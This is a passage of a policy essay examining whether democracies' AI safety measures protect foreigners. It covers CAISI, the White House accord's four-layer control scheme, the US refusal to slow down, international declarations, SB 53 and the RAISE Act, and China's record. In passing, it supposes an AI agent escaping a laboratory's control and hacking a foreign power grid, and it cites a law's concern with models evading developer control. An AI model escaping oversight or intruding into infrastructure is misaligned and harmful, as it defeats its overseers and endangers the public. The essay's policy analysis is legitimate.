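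The American institute's purpose changed more. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its duties. CAISI tests models for risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden weaknesses in rivals' AI systems. It must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and secure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

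MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, takes the more favourable view that the institute is continuing its core mission under a new name. CAISI's later actions support this view. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024.

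An institute with a national remit often protects foreigners too, because they also benefit when its testing leads a developer to fix a dangerous model. The remit matters more when the institute has to choose between tests. Suppose it can run only one. It could test whether a model can break into the control software of American power stations, or into software that only South Asian power stations use. An institute with a duty to protect American security would run the first test, even if the second would protect ten times as many people.

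Britain's promise to protect its allies is harder to explain with the selectorate argument. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said it would share the institute's research with allies. If it withheld that research from everyone else, the research would be a club good, but for a club much larger than Britain. French and Japanese citizens have no more say over who governs Britain than Chinese citizens do, so voting rights cannot explain why Britain would treat them differently. A better explanation is that allies can offer something in return.

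On its government web page, Britain's AI Security Institute now describes its mission more broadly, as giving "governments" a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It does not limit this to Britain or its allies.

### Voluntary rules for American companies

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing. It also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. This is close to the earlier example of a government that repairs flaws only in its own country's hospitals and power stations. But many of those flaws will be in software used worldwide,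 so foreigners will also benefit once its makers fix them.

The US government has intervened more than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

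On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
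|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers of the model | Monitor its capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor | Assess the controls again |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company acts on them |

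The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump described it to reporters as morally binding. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

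The weakness of the voluntary accord is poor evidence that American leaders neglect foreigners in particular, because it leaves American voters exposed too. A company that ignores its auditor's warning about a dangerous model endangers people both in the United States and abroad. The Environmental Protection Agency's decision to put no value on climate damage likewise exposes Americans as well as foreigners.

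### Refusing to slow down with China

In September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk asked the AI industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies consider the companies' warnings exaggerated or self-serving.

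Trump gave his reasons more fully after Xi Jinping, China's president, visited Washington later that month. He said the United States should not cooperate with China on AI because the United States was "leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that heavy regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. Both remarks appear in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report.

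The two leaders showed the contest incentive clearly when they argued that a national lead is valuable and that caution might lose it. But a lead can also be a reason for caution, since in Gan's model it gives a country time to pause. Trump treated the American lead as something to extend rather than as time to work on safety.

He also called the fear that AI threatens humanity a hoax. A leader who believes that has little reason to give anything up for safety, however much he cares about foreigners. His refusal to slow down is therefore weaker evidence of how American leaders value lives abroad than it would be if he accepted the danger and refused anyway.

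The administration has been more open to cooperation on narrower problems. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was highly sceptical of international bodies that try to govern AI. But he saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not yet decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Americans already suffer these harms, so the administration would have reason to cooperate on them even if it had no concern for people in other countries.

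### Declarations with and without the United States

The United States has not endorsed several international statements on AI that other democracies have. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries made a non-binding pledge to keep AI safe, open, inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain declined to sign, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, according to eWeek. In February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed principles for the military use of AI. Pandey (2026) reports in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that neither the United States nor China endorsed them.

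On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States did not sign, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

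The United States also withdrew its support from the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the scientific evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The first edition, published in January 2025, listed the US Department of Commerce among its backers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the United States did not. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, confirmed that American officials commented on drafts but declined to endorse the final version.

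| Statement or report | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | No | Yes | Australia, Canada, India and Japan joined, Britain did not |
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | No | Yes | Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and many others |
| Military AI principles, February 2026 | No | No | 35 of 85 countries present |
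| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | France and Canada among six |

Canada and the United States both have large winning coalitions, but they made opposite choices about the Paris declaration and the Paris Call. Coalition size therefore can't explain the American absences on its own. The choices are also weak evidence of what a government will do when safety becomes expensive. Signing requires almost nothing of a government, and in climate policy the democracies that promised most did not clearly cut emissions fastest. The Paris declaration also covered many aims besides safety, so a government worried about catastrophe might still have had reasons to refuse it.

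### What governments have shared

The *International AI Safety Report* is a small global public good. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and the British government publishes it under an open licence that lets people in any country copy and use it. The government's AI Security Institute helps run the report's secretariat. The institute continued this work after changing its name, so a national focus on security has not stopped it from helping other countries.

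In May 2026, Singapore's government also brought together researchers to discuss AI safety. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out the research priorities they agreed on. The contributors came from 13 countries and included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei, and from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. Olson and Zeckhauser's model predicts that a small country like Singapore would leave this work to larger ones. However, hosting a meeting is cheap and brings the host some influence. Singapore's elections are also less competitive than those of most democracies, so its example is weak evidence for the effect of a large coalition.

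Both projects mostly share knowledge that researchers had already published or were willing to discuss with competitors. They do not show that a government would publish a method its own companies could use to get ahead.

At the end of Xi's visit in September 2026, the United States and China also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, despite Trump's refusal to work with Xi on governing AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

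Self-interest is enough to explain the incident channel. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory's control and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Without a quick explanation, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an American attack and retaliate. A phone call could prevent that without helping China build better models. People in other countries would also be safer, since a conflict between the two powers could easily harm them.

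Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account stressed keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, Voice of America reported that month. Neither side has said how it would check that the other was keeping any such promise, though in Gan and Harstad's models such checks determine whether a promise lasts.

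All 193 members of the United Nations took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. In the consultations beforehand, according to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At the Dialogue, the American delegation spoke about adoption and economic growth. The governments' preference for capacity probably reflects national wealth more than coalition size, since they included both democracies and autocracies, and many poor countries with little AI of their own.

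### State laws and foreign victims

American states have gone further than the federal government in making safety measures compulsory. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

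California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both protect foreigners, although neither was written for that purpose. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. The definition doesn't require victims to live in California or be American citizens, so an attack that killed 60 people in Lagos would count just as much as one that killed 60 in Los Angeles. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, also without regard to nationality.

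Counting foreign victims required little sacrifice from these legislators, because a company that writes a plan to stop its model from helping terrorists will write much the same plan whether the law covers victims in one state or in the whole world. The laws are therefore not good evidence that Californians or New Yorkers would make sacrifices to protect people abroad. But they support the argument that voters' own stakes can produce global safety, because a legislature that wants to protect its own residents from a model has to regulate the model itself, which people abroad also use.

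The laws would be better evidence of concern for foreigners if they required something only foreigners needed. For example, legislators could have required companies to report incidents to the governments of affected countries, but under SB 53, developers report them to California officials.

### What American voters want

In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development. In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, described in KSL's report, 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and about 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The poll is evidence against the idea that democratic leaders refuse to slow AI because their voters want to win the AI race.

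Those answers do not show what people would choose if slowing down let China catch up. The majority for a slowdown was small, and it would disappear if about one in ten of its supporters changed their minds when China was mentioned. Americans' answers about a war with Iran suggest that naming an enemy can affect responses a great deal. People might answer differently again if offered a joint slowdown with China, because they could favour caution without accepting second place.

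The 73 percent figure is also about harm "to society", which most respondents probably took to mean American society. Someone can want more safety without caring about foreigners. A voter who wants AI to slow down may still choose a candidate for other reasons. The poll makes it harder to argue that public enthusiasm for a race forced Trump to reject a slowdown, but it does not show that rejecting one would have lost him many votes.

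### China's record

China, where a leader needs a much smaller coalition, has often sounded more cautious about AI than the United States. During his visit to Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China also signed the 2025 Paris declaration and nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*.

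In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an attempt to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, so it may increase China's influence more than it improves safety. A Chinese government research academy has also invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. If that led to shared tests for dangerous capabilities, those tests would be a global safety good.

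The United States has built its own groups. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of computer chips and rare minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that in November the United States agreed with eight other governments to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. These are club goods for friendly countries. They may make members more secure but do little to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe for everyone.

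China's caution has limits too. Like the United States, it stayed out of the military principles and the Paris Call. Chinese companies also release some of the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and warn that the dangers spread across borders and are irreversible once a developer publishes the weights. American and European companies release such models too, but the Chinese releases show that China's statements about control do not prevent its companies from creating risks abroad.

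China may also favour cooperation because it is behind. With about 15 percent of the leading computing power, it has less to lose from a shared limit than the United States, which has 75 percent. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each government as seeing the other as the problem, so each can call for safety while blaming its rival for the lack of it. The comparison gives no sign that a larger coalition has made the United States more careful about harm abroad, but two countries in such different positions are too few to show that it has made the United States less careful.

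### Rival explanations for national focus

American policy has changed much faster than the size of the American winning coalition. The Commerce Department backed the first *International AI Safety Report*, and the next administration declined to back the second. Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that by September 2026, the White House and its allies were almost alone in insisting that AI development must speed up without government rules. The change of administration explains this shift better than any feature that democracies share.

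It does not explain everything, because Britain also moved towards national security. Kyle belonged to a centre-left government, and he renamed the British institute almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration. But the two governments disagreed about the *International AI Safety Report*, so whatever moved them both towards national security did not make Britain leave international scientific work.

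Lobbying by AI companies would explain some events better than others. One would expect companies to prefer an accord without legal duties. But when the heads of leading companies asked for a slowdown, the president refused within days, which shows that the government was not simply following their wishes. The request is not proof of altruism, since a company that fears its rivals may want everyone to slow down because it would fall behind if it did so alone.

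Rivalry with China fits more of the record than either of these. It explains why the United States would test Chinese models for hidden weaknesses, protect supply chains with friendly governments and refuse to share the technology it leads in. It also explains why the United States would accept an incident channel, which lowers the risk of war without helping China catch up. An autocracy in the same position would have much the same reasons to do these things. Rivalry does not explain the American withdrawal from the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises existing research and would give China no secrets.

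Coalition size therefore plays a modest role. Leaders who answer to millions of voters may find a national victory in AI especially attractive, and Trump's language is consistent with that. Kyle's statement that a government's main job is to protect its own citizens also fits the claim that these leaders put foreigners second. But leaders of autocracies could say the same, and nobody has compared AI safety policies across enough countries to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of wealth, alliances and position in the AI race.

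A better test would be a safety measure that burdens a democracy's own voters and mainly helps people in other countries. Britain's work on the *International AI Safety Report* comes closest, but it costs little, and British officials need the same information.
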